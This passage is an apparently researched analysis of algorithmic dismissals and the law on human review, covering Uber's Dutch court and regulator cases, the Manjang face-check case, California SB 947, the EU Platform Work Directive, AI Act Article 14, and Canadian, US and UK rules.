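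Some of the drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. They relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects. Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that helps workers obtain data about themselves, supported the cases.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's claim that its staff had been involved in the decisions to close the drivers' accounts, and found that those decisions were therefore not solely automated. The court regarded the temporary block that followed a fraud signal as automated, but held that it had no lasting effect on the driver and so fell outside Article 22.

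By contrast, a ruling made public in April 2021 favored a different group of drivers. The court annulled Uber's "automated decisions" about their alleged fraud and the closing of their accounts, according to the order quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). However, this was a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not take part. Uber said it had not known about the case.

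The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In a default case like the April one, a Dutch court normally grants the claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded. No one had told the court about Uber's reviewers, and it did not have to decide whether their review was useful. The April ruling is therefore weak evidence of how Uber made its decisions.

### What the appeal court wanted to know about the reviewers

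The drivers who had lost in March appealed. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding on human review, in one of three linked judgments about Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company.

The case concerned four drivers. Uber had told each of them that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details, while the fourth described the behaviour that had led to the decision.

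Uber argued that its fraud software only started the process and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. It said its internal protocols required staff to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. This would be meaningful human review if staff followed the protocols, had time to investigate and could clear the driver.

The court was not convinced that this had happened. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers in Kraków had, or how they had influenced the result, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release that quotes the judgment. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers who received vague messages, or let them give their side.

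Uber also could not give the court examples or numbers of cases in which its risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make the block permanent, according to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the human role to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It therefore treated the three decisions as solely automated, although two employees had taken part in each.

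The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement sufficiently plausible. His case is a useful comparison because the software and the department were the same as for the other drivers. In an interview, a driver can explain that the road was closed, and the interviewer can check. But an interview could also become a formality in which an employee reads out the accusation and then closes the account whatever the driver says. In later cases, a court might need to ask how often interviews changed the result.

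Adding a second reviewer also helps less than it seems to if both reviewers see the same evidence. Suppose each reviewer upholds 95 of 100 false accusations, and Uber closes an account only if both agree. If they decide independently, about 90 of the 100 innocent drivers still lose their accounts. If the second reviewer usually follows the first, the number is closer to 95. A single reviewer who calls the driver could easily do better.

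The final paragraph of WageIndicator's summary describes the opposite outcome, that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. The District Court concluded this in 2021, but the appeal court reversed it, according to both BDK Advokati and Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The paragraph therefore looks like a mistake.

Worker Info Exchange calls the four drivers innocent and the accusations spurious. According to BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had used an unlawful method to accuse three drivers of fraud, but did not decide whether any of them had committed it. The three had no opportunity to clear themselves, and Uber lost its chance to prove the accusations.

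Deactivation could affect drivers beyond their work for Uber. The court noted that drivers could no longer earn back what they had invested in their work, and that an accusation of fraud might affect their taxi licences. Uber also wrote to a driver in August 2020 that it might notify the police in some circumstances. In London, ride-hailing companies have to tell the transport authority when they dismiss a driver, according to the union, so the body that issues the driver's taxi licence could learn of a false accusation.

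### Uber's trade secrets

Uber had also refused to explain its fraud detection to the drivers. It argued that the information was a trade secret, that competitors could exploit it, and that cheats could use it to avoid being caught. The last argument has some force. If Uber disclosed, for example, that its software ignored detours of less than two kilometres, a dishonest driver could keep detours below that length.

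Uber had refused to explain anything, and the court found that it had not shown that a complete refusal was necessary or proportionate. Uber could have given a driver the date, the route and the reason for suspicion while keeping most of its rules secret. Those details would let a driver answer an accusation about a trip without knowing the formula that flagged it, whereas Houston's teachers needed far more information to check a score.

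The linked judgments also required companies to explain other automated decisions. Uber had to tell drivers how it used their data and profiles to set pay and allocate trips, and Ola had to give information about the "fraud probability scores" it used when deciding who received work. A driver with a poor score might keep the account but earn less, without receiving any notice to contest.

Uber did not give two deactivated drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom, the explanation the court had ordered. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

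Uber continued to defend its reviewers in a statement in TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant ‘meaningful human review’ exists following fresh calls*. It said that people had made the decisions, that the earlier court had acknowledged this, and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers, deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in "very specific circumstances". Uber is right that a judgment about three drivers does not prove that all its reviews were symbolic, but the judges had asked for evidence about other drivers and Uber had not provided it.

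### Pa Edrissa Manjang's photographs

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, started working for Uber Eats, Uber's food-delivery service, in November 2019. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, telling him it had found "continued mismatches" between the photographs he took of his face to log in. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, said he did not know how the process that led to his ban worked and had no effective way to challenge it.

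Face checks have a legitimate purpose, because some couriers lend or rent their accounts to people who have not passed the company's checks, and customers want to know that the person at the door is the one named in the app. But an honest courier has to pass the check repeatedly. If the software wrongly rejects one in every 100 honest photographs, and the app asks a courier for three photographs a day, five days a week, the courier has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one wrong rejection in any given week, assuming the errors are independent.

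The errors are unlikely to be independent. If the profile photograph is dark, or if the software performs worse on darker skin, one courier may fail repeatedly while most others never fail. Ten failures may then all have the same cause, but a reviewer who only counts them will see overwhelming evidence that somebody else is using the account. Comparing the faces or making a short video call could reveal the mistake in minutes.

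Manjang brought a claim in an employment tribunal, alleging racial discrimination. The Commission and the ADCU helped pay for it. Uber tried to have the tribunal throw the claim out early but failed, and the tribunal set aside 17 days for a full hearing in November 2024. The two sides settled in March 2024, and Manjang received a payment.

After the settlement, Uber said that its face checks included human review and that automated verification was not why Manjang temporarily lost access. This is hard to reconcile with the message about mismatches, unless Uber meant that an employee had also looked at the photographs and thought they showed different people. In that case, the reviewer failed to correct the error and may have trusted the software's flag. Because the case was settled, no tribunal decided which explanation was true or whether the software discriminated against Black couriers.

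### The French complaint

The Dutch regulator's case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of 171 drivers in France. The Ligue added to the complaint in 2021. The CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because the GDPR generally gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment.

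The complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU, as well as deactivations, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The figure of 171 complainants is therefore not a count of drivers who lost their accounts. The Dutch authority dealt with the other issues first, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data to the United States. Uber is contesting both fines. The authority had also fined Uber €600,000 in 2018, so the latest fine is its fourth against the company.

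### What the regulator found

The authority decided that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions. Some reports, such as *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026), date the events from 2020 to 2022, but the regulator's statements use the longer period.

The software tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them. When it flagged possible fraud or low ratings, it deactivated the driver's account, which stopped their income from Uber. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority as saying that "there was no human assessment here". Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first.

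The authority objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and to both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. In the 2023 judgment, the Court of Appeal had dealt with permanent deactivations for fraud. Together, the two decisions cover most of what Uber's software could do to an account, apart from the face checks.

| Reason | Temporary deactivation | Permanent deactivation |
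|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Regulator: no human involvement. Uber: usually brief | Court of Appeal: human role not shown to be more than symbolic for three of four drivers. Uber: staff reviewed these cases |
| Low ratings | Regulator: no human involvement | Regulator: no human involvement. Uber: never automated |

The distinction between a symbolic reviewer and no reviewer affects what Uber has to prove. In the 2023 case, Uber named a team and described a procedure, but lost because it could not show that the team had influenced the outcome. To answer the regulator's finding on ratings, Uber has to show first that somebody looked at the driver's case, and then that this person could have decided differently.

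The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a company that makes such decisions must, when it collects people's data, give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. A message that an account is closed comes too late. Drivers need to know beforehand that a detour, for example, could stop them from working, so that they can record why they took it.

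This failure makes the lack of human review worse, because people rarely ask for it if they do not know they can. Almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in when software decides something about them, according to a survey that the authority published in April 2026, reported in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

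The authority did not have to decide whether a particular driver had cheated or deserved a low rating to make either finding, because an automatic deactivation can be unlawful even if the software was right. The authority has not published how many drivers Uber deactivated this way, or how many of them the software had wrongly flagged.

### How the authority set the fine

The GDPR caps fines for this kind of breach at 4 per cent of a large company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The authority put Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85 per cent of turnover and 46 per cent of the maximum. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023.

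The authority used Uber's 2025 turnover in setting the fine, so the amount depends partly on how large Uber was long after the conduct ended. The later figure helps the fine deter Uber and others, because a fine that a company would have noticed in 2018 might be trivial to it eight years later. However, the total is a poor guide to how much money the drivers lost. The authority did not say how much of the fine was for the automated decisions and how much was for the lack of information.

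A large fine can make reviews worth paying for even if regulators seldom impose one. If a platform saves €10 million a year by employing no reviewers, but faces a 5 per cent chance each year of an €825 million fine, the expected cost of the fine is about €41 million a year. The saving and the probability are invented. With the same saving and fine, a platform that thinks the chance is below about 1.2 per cent would still expect to save money by not reviewing.

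The fine goes to the Dutch state, so the drivers receive nothing from it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, according to its founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye. Drivers would then have to show what they lost, which a regulator does not need to do to impose a fine.

### Uber's defence

Uber's most important claim, that it never automated permanent deactivations, contradicts the regulator's finding on ratings. Gore-Langton reports a weaker version, that Uber "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would suggest it once did. Sterling, who had seen the authority's decision and reported Uber's response for Reuters, uses the word "never", so that is probably the company's position.

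Uber should be able to prove this claim if it is true. A company that reviews deactivations normally has a record of who reviewed each one, when, and what they decided. The most useful record would be a list of low-rated drivers whom the software selected for permanent deactivation but an employee decided to keep.

Uber's second argument is about temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which it says were usually brief. It does not seem to claim that a person approved each block beforehand, so the dispute is mainly about whether a short block affects a driver seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. In 2021 the District Court thought it did not. The regulator disagreed because a blocked driver cannot earn through Uber.

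Uber's argument has some merit. If software detects that a thief has taken over an account, the platform should not have to wait until Monday for an employee to block it. An hour-long block during an investigation is also very different from a two-week one. But "usually brief" describes the typical block, and the drivers with the most to complain about are those blocked for longer. Many short blocks can also add up. If 10,000 drivers each lose two days, they lose 20,000 days of work in total, as much as 100 drivers losing 200 days each. Uber could support its argument by publishing how long the blocks lasted and how many ended with the driver cleared.

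Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because the deactivations affected few drivers. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 for low ratings. If the other four years were similar, the total would be 630 drivers, and the fine would come to about €1.3 million per driver.

That is a striking amount, but 126 is too narrow a count. It covers one reason for deactivation in one of the five years, 2021, when the pandemic still reduced travel. As reported, it also leaves out everyone Uber blocked for suspected fraud, who may be a much larger group. If Uber shows that few drivers were affected in total, it could reasonably argue for a smaller fine, but not that it broke no rules.

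Uber says that the regulator examined old policies, that people are now involved in deactivation decisions, and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). The authority accepts that the violations have stopped. This is good for current drivers, but a change made after 2022 cannot show that people reviewed the decisions in 2019. Uber would also have to show that its new reviewers do more than the risk team did for the three drivers in the 2023 case.

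### The pending appeal

Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has made a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator's findings, including that Uber permanently deactivated drivers without human involvement, are therefore still open to challenge.

Uber has some reason to hope for a lower fine. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or were under challenge. A court in Luxembourg sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. Courts can reduce or cancel a fine because of procedural or calculation errors, so a lower fine would not necessarily mean that people had reviewed the deactivations.

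PPC Land also suggests that the European Commission's proposed changes to Article 22 would have altered the analysis. That may be true of the contract exception, since Uber could argue that it needs automatic blocks to run its agreements with drivers. But Uber would still have had to offer drivers human intervention afterwards and explain why it had told them so little.

### A Californian lawsuit over appeals

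The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and the argument there is more about what happens after a deactivation. Rideshare Drivers United, an organisation of app-based drivers in California, is behind a lawsuit filed in April 2026 over Uber's appeals process. California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors. It also requires companies to offer an appeals process to drivers whose contracts they terminate, a protection that most American contractors lack.

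Stephen Normandin's attempts to appeal at Amazon Flex suggest that a right to appeal does not guarantee that the reviewer can find a mistake. A useful appeal for a driver whom Uber accuses of fraud would start with the trips in question and the reason for suspicion. It would go to someone who can read the messages, speak to the driver and restore the account. The driver would also need a quick answer, since car loan payments continue while the account is closed.

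## Laws and rules that require a person to decide

California's Proposition 22 lets drivers appeal after a platform ends their contracts. Another California law, Senate Bill 947, requires a person to check software's output before an employer uses it to dismiss someone. The law covers only employees, so it will not help drivers who work as contractors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

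### What SB 947 requires

The law applies to anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). That includes cities, school districts and companies that supply labour to others. Small employers are not exempt, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. This reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use output for the decision if it cannot corroborate that output or if the reviewer concludes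 that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

This makes SB 947 stricter than a rule that only requires a person to be involved. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a score is right has to leave it out of the decision. Houston's school district, by contrast, used scores that neither it nor its teachers could check. But a district in Houston's position might still satisfy SB 947 by pointing to the principal's rating of the teacher's lessons, even if the principal had adjusted that rating to fit the score.

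The law sets no minimum time or training for the reviewer, and the manager who wants the dismissal may also do the review. In June 2026 the bill still required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation," according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The final version requires only corroboration.

An employer that relied primarily on a system must also give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied on the system and that a person corroborated the output, name someone to contact, and mention the ban on retaliation. On request, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data. The description could show, for example, which late arrivals the system counted, but the employer does not have to disclose the formula or colleagues'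 data.

The law has two exemptions. A union contract can waive it if the contract does so explicitly, sets pay and conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also does not apply where federal rules or contracts on aircraft development, national security, defence or space make the system necessary.

The definition of an automated decision system may exclude more cases than either exemption. The system must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and produce something like a score or recommendation. Databases, calculators, and identity and access management tools do not count. A value-added score would almost certainly qualify. The program that locked out Ibrahim Diallo acted on an end date in a record and then closed his accounts, so his employer could argue that it was outside the definition. That argument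 is stronger for simpler software, though a court might disagree because "data analytics" is a broad term.

### When an employer "primarily relies" on software

The statute does not define "primarily relies", and an article in the National Law Review predicts litigation over it. Suppose a manager dismisses an employee because of a low productivity score and a supervisor's critical report. A court could ask whether the score or the report counted for more, or whether the manager would have dismissed the employee without the score. If the score drew the manager's attention to the employee and the report then convinced the manager to dismiss them, the report counted for more, but the manager would not have dismissed the employee without the score.

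Employers have a reason to prefer the narrower reading, because the duties to corroborate, notify and describe the data apply only when an employer relies primarily on the score. An employer that decides it relied on the score only secondarily sends no notice, so the employee may never learn that software was involved.

The burden of proof partly makes up for this. Once the employee or the authorities show that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no record of the manager's reasons may find that difficult. But showing that the employer used a system is harder when the employer did not send the notice, which would have been the best evidence.

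California's labor commissioner can investigate, order temporary relief and fine employers $500 per violation. Public prosecutors can also sue. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed that provision, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. According to the National Law Review article, workers may try to enforce the law anyway through a separate statute that lets employees sue over breaches of the labor code.

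A $500 penalty deters only employers that expect to be caught fairly often. Suppose each review takes $20 of a manager's time, which is 4 per cent of the penalty. An employer would then save money by skipping reviews if it expected a penalty for fewer than 4 per cent of them. The actual financial risk is higher because a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

### The vetoed bill and the objections

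SB 947 is a narrower version of SB 7, which the legislature passed in September 2025 and Newsom vetoed in October. Legislators removed much of SB 947's content between June 2026 and its final passage at the end of August. The table compares the main provisions.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
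| Human check before dismissal | Review using personnel files and other evidence | Independent investigation | Corroboration |
| Notice | Before use and after a decision | After a decision | After a decision |
| Access to the worker's own data | Last 12 months | Copy of last 12 months | Description |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

Newsom's first objection, which the Assembly committee quotes, was that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools. An employer would have had to notify workers at least 30 days before using a system, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. The bill regulated decisions about schedules, training and job tasks as well as dismissals, as Mintz's *California Passes "No Robo Bosses" Act* (2025) explains. A program that only assigned shifts could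 therefore have required a notice.

Newsom had a point about harmless tools, but workers who first learn of a system when they are dismissed have had no reason to keep evidence. A narrower bill could have kept the advance notice requirement for systems that employers use in dismissals.

He also objected to the ban on using customer ratings as the main input. He thought ratings could help employers reward good employees, and that lawmakers should instead address specific unfair uses of them. SB 947 does not restrict ratings, and it lists online customer reviews as possible corroboration. This corroboration could be circular. If passengers mark a driver down for a foreign accent, and the employer checks the low score against the same passengers' reviews, the human reviewer may find plenty of support for an unfair result.

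The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against SB 947. The coalition argued that the bill regulated low-risk uses, would expose even the smallest employers to costly litigation and might discourage tools that reduce bias. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, objected to the documentation employers would need. These groups were objecting to earlier versions of the bill, and later changes addressed some of their objections by removing coverage of contractors and workers' right to sue. Uber and Lyft were among the registered opponents. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* notes that the protections for gig workers were dropped.

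Amazon's JFK8 warehouse issued more than 13,000 warnings, suspensions and firings in a year. If a Californian warehouse issued as many and spent ten minutes corroborating each, the work would take about 2,170 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year. Notices and record-keeping would add to that. The burden is proportionally heavier for a small company, which may have to learn the rules for a single dismissal.

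The unions that sponsored the bill cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers. Of those, 20 per cent said they let AI make final decisions with no human input. The survey is weak evidence of how often software fires people, because ResumeBuilder sells help with job applications and managers may have understood "critical decisions" in different ways.

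### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers many of the people whom SB 947 leaves out. Its rules on software protect both employees and self-employed people who work through a platform. A platform organises paid work at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making, so an ordinary factory is not covered. The company can be based anywhere, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, so a Californian company with couriers in Milan has to comply.

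Under the directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Mondaq's *The gig is up* lists suspensions alongside dismissals. Even a brief suspension needs a human decision, although Uber has defended its automated blocks partly by saying that most were brief. A platform that wants to block a stolen account at 3 a.m. therefore has to pay someone to be on duty.

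Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, says these staff need competence, training and authority, including the right to override automated decisions. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how decisions made or supported by software have affected their workers, according to another National Law Review article. The rule on closing accounts requires only that a person make the decision. It does not expressly require that person to verify the software's output.

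Under Article 11 of the directive, a worker must receive written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect, and can discuss the decision with a contact person. The worker can then request a review and must receive a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. People who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online platforms do not get these rights, so some self-employed workers may have to rely on that regulation's complaints procedure.

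The directive also presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, though the platform can try to prove otherwise. For contracts already in place on 2 December 2026, this presumption applies only from that date, according to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The presumption can bring paid leave and protection from dismissal, but the rule that a person must close the account applies even to workers who are not employees.

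### National laws after the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (EUobserver, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Sweden had met some of the requirements.

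Eight countries, including Germany, had not published even a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Poland published one in August and received more than 700 comments on it. By the deadline, its labour ministry could not give a date for sending the bill to the cabinet, according to Interia's opinion article *Minął unijny termin*.

Some late laws may also reduce existing protection. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warned that the Czech government might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour law in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Czech labour ministry had not responded to EUobserver's request for comment by the time EUobserver published.

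The European Commission can now send formal warnings to the late countries and eventually take them to the EU's highest court. The court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a delay in adopting whistle-blower rules. Couriers get nothing from such fines, and a directive generally does not bind a private company until national law implements it. A courier in Germany who loses an account without human review therefore has to rely on the GDPR and ordinary German law for now.

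New York City has its own law in this area, Local Law 52, but a court issued an injunction against it in July 2026.

### One dismissal under both laws

Marta, an invented courier, delivers groceries for a company whose app schedules her shifts. Over three months the app scheduled 60 shifts and recorded 12 as missed. A program compared her with other couriers, gave her a low reliability score and recommended dismissal. She had been on approved medical leave for nine of the 12 shifts, but the leave was recorded in her personnel file and not in the app. Excluding those nine shifts, she had missed three out of 51, or about 6 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. Her manager read only the recommendation and dismissed her.

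SB 947 would not help Marta if she were a contractor in California in September 2027. If she were an employee, the program would probably count as an automated decision system because it used data on many couriers to produce a score. If it had only counted missed shifts, the company might argue that it was a calculator rather than an automated decision system.

The company can say it did not rely solely on the program, since the manager agreed with it. But he read nothing else, so the company would struggle to deny that it relied primarily on the output. It therefore had to corroborate the decision. The statute allows a reviewer to do this with either the shift records or the personnel file. The shift records would confirm the program's count of 12 missed shifts, and only the personnel file would show the leave and reveal the mistake. A reviewer who found the leave would have to treat the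 score as misleading, and the company could not use it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives a similar example, in which a reviewer discovers that apparent chronic absence was protected leave.

If the company checked only the shift records, Marta could still argue that it violated SB 947's separate ban on using the program to break employment law, because firing someone for taking protected leave is generally illegal. Her case would then depend on leave law as much as on the duty to corroborate. She could not make this argument if a fault in the app had produced false records of the nine missed shifts.

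The company must send Marta a notice with the dismissal. She can then ask for a description of her data and would probably recognise the dates in it. The contact person must give her information but does not have to reopen the case. If she complains to the labor commissioner, the company must show that it corroborated the decision. Her protection is still limited, because Californian employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. A company that cannot use the score may dismiss her on another lawful ground.

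Suppose Marta works in Italy, under a national law that follows the directive closely. The law required a person to decide on her dismissal, and her manager did. He might satisfy the law's wording without opening her file, although a court could find that reading a recommendation and agreeing with it is not a decision. But the platform must give her written reasons by the day the dismissal takes effect. If the reason is "missed 12 of 60 shifts", she knows what to answer, and she can send proof of her leave and get a reply within two weeks.

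The Californian law is stronger before the dismissal, because it bars a company from using a score it cannot corroborate. After the dismissal, Marta gets more from the directive, which gives her reasons, a review and a deadline, possibly even if she is self-employed. An employer following both would check the personnel file first, write down what it found, and let her respond before she lost any shifts.

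### Immigration and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many immigration systems as high-risk. These include software that assesses the risk a traveller poses or helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. The Act also covers systems that employers use to evaluate, promote or dismiss workers, so Marta's Italian employer would have duties under it.

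Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and ignore or override it. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias and let them interrupt the system. A separate article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

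These duties make an override possible but do not specify when an official should use it. A caseworker with good training and a working "reject" button can comply with Article 14 and still accept every recommendation. SB 947, by contrast, specifies what the employer must do with an output nobody can corroborate but does not require training for the reviewer.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. An authority may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Under that exception, border officers might be able to detain a traveller after only one of them has compared the faces. The other oversight duties would still apply. The two-person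 rule does not cover risk scores or written summaries.

The argument for the exception is that two checks take time and staff, which a busy border post may not have. But a false match at a border can quickly lead to detention or refusal of entry, and the person may have no lawyer. A government could reduce the workload by requiring the second check only before an officer detains someone or turns them away.

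Software on the Act's list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, poses no significant risk and does not profile people. The developer of a tool that summarizes asylum interviews might claim this exemption, but the claim would be doubtful because an omission from a summary can decide a case.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 14 does not bind immigration authorities or employers, but the GDPR still restricts solely automated decisions.

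### Canadian and US government rules

The requirements in Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* depend on how much harm a decision can do. The directive applies to systems that federal departments, including the immigration department, developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It covers technology that assists an official as well as technology that replaces one. Unlike SB 947, it expressly includes systems that follow fixed rules, so a simple database match could fall within it. It does not cover national security systems.

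Before using a system, the department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, where the effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, software can make the decision without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision. Deporting a refugee would fall under level III or IV, but refusing a tourist visa might not, even if the applicant missed a funeral as a result.

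This focuses officials' time where mistakes do the most harm, but much depends on the department's own assessment. If a department rates a system at level II, no official has to make the final decision, so a department short of staff has some reason to choose that rating. The directive requires departments to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least challenge them. It also requires an explanation and information about how to appeal. But it is an internal government policy and does not give an applicant the kind of enforceable right that a statute would.

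The current US guidance is a memorandum, M-25-21, that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, train the staff who use them and arrange suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply.

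"Principal basis" raises much the same problem as "primarily relies". An immigration agency can say that the software only helped and that an officer made the decision based on the whole file. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum creates no right that a migrant can enforce in court. Because it concerns AI, an agency could also argue that it does not apply to a database match like the one ICE ran on foreign students.

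### Changes to the European ban on automated decisions

The United Kingdom used to share the EU's general ban on solely automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the ban with a broader permission from February 2026. Organisations can now rely on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data when they let software alone make a significant decision. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

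British data law now allows most decisions to be made without a person, as long as one is available afterwards. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or religion. That rule could affect the Home Office's enforcement tool, which uses ethnicity and health markers, if officials ever let it decide by itself. British employees can still challenge a dismissal under unfair-dismissal law.

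The new approach can help applicants by speeding up approvals. If software can safely approve a simple visa renewal, nobody benefits from waiting for an official to agree. But the Act allows automated refusals on the same terms. A legislature could get faster approvals without that risk by letting software approve applications but requiring a person to make any refusal.

The EU's proposed change to Article 22 still awaits the European Parliament's position, so the existing article remains in force. The Council's looser contract exception would help Marta's employer if it had dismissed her with no manager involved, unless it was a platform in a country with the new national law. In that case, the Platform Work Directive would still require a person to make the decision.

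### The protection that workers and migrants get

Migrants have more to lose than most employees, but the rules on human review are in some ways weaker for them. An employer in California must discard an output it cannot corroborate and must prove that it complied. Neither the AI Act, the Canadian directive nor the US memorandum requires an immigration officer to discard an unconfirmed flag. The directive and the memorandum are instructions from a government to its own staff, and both exclude national security systems.

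Migrants have some protection that many employees lack. A government usually needs a legal ground to end someone's status, and a court can review whether the evidence supports it. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy won her case under ordinary administrative law, without any rule on AI, because a dismissed shoplifting charge was not a legal ground for terminating her record. A California employee whose employer needs no ground to fire them cannot make that argument. But migrants need to reach a court to use this protection, and they may already be in detention or abroad.

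Confirming a flag at the immigration stage can also come too late. Suppose Marta's visa depends on her job, and an agency compares the visa register with her employer's payroll. The program correctly flags her because she is no longer on the payroll. An officer calls the company, which confirms that it dismissed her. The officer has the right person, an accurate record and independent confirmation, and under many sponsorship rules that would be enough to end her status. The error is in the shift app, which the officer has never seen. Her best chance of keeping the visa was for the manager to open her personnel file before dismissing her.

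## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

California's SB 947 and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act both assume that a person reviewing software's output can often tell when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption using hiring exercises, prediction tasks and criminal court records. Reviewers frequently follow bad advice and reject good advice, although a minority of judges do better than the software they overrule.

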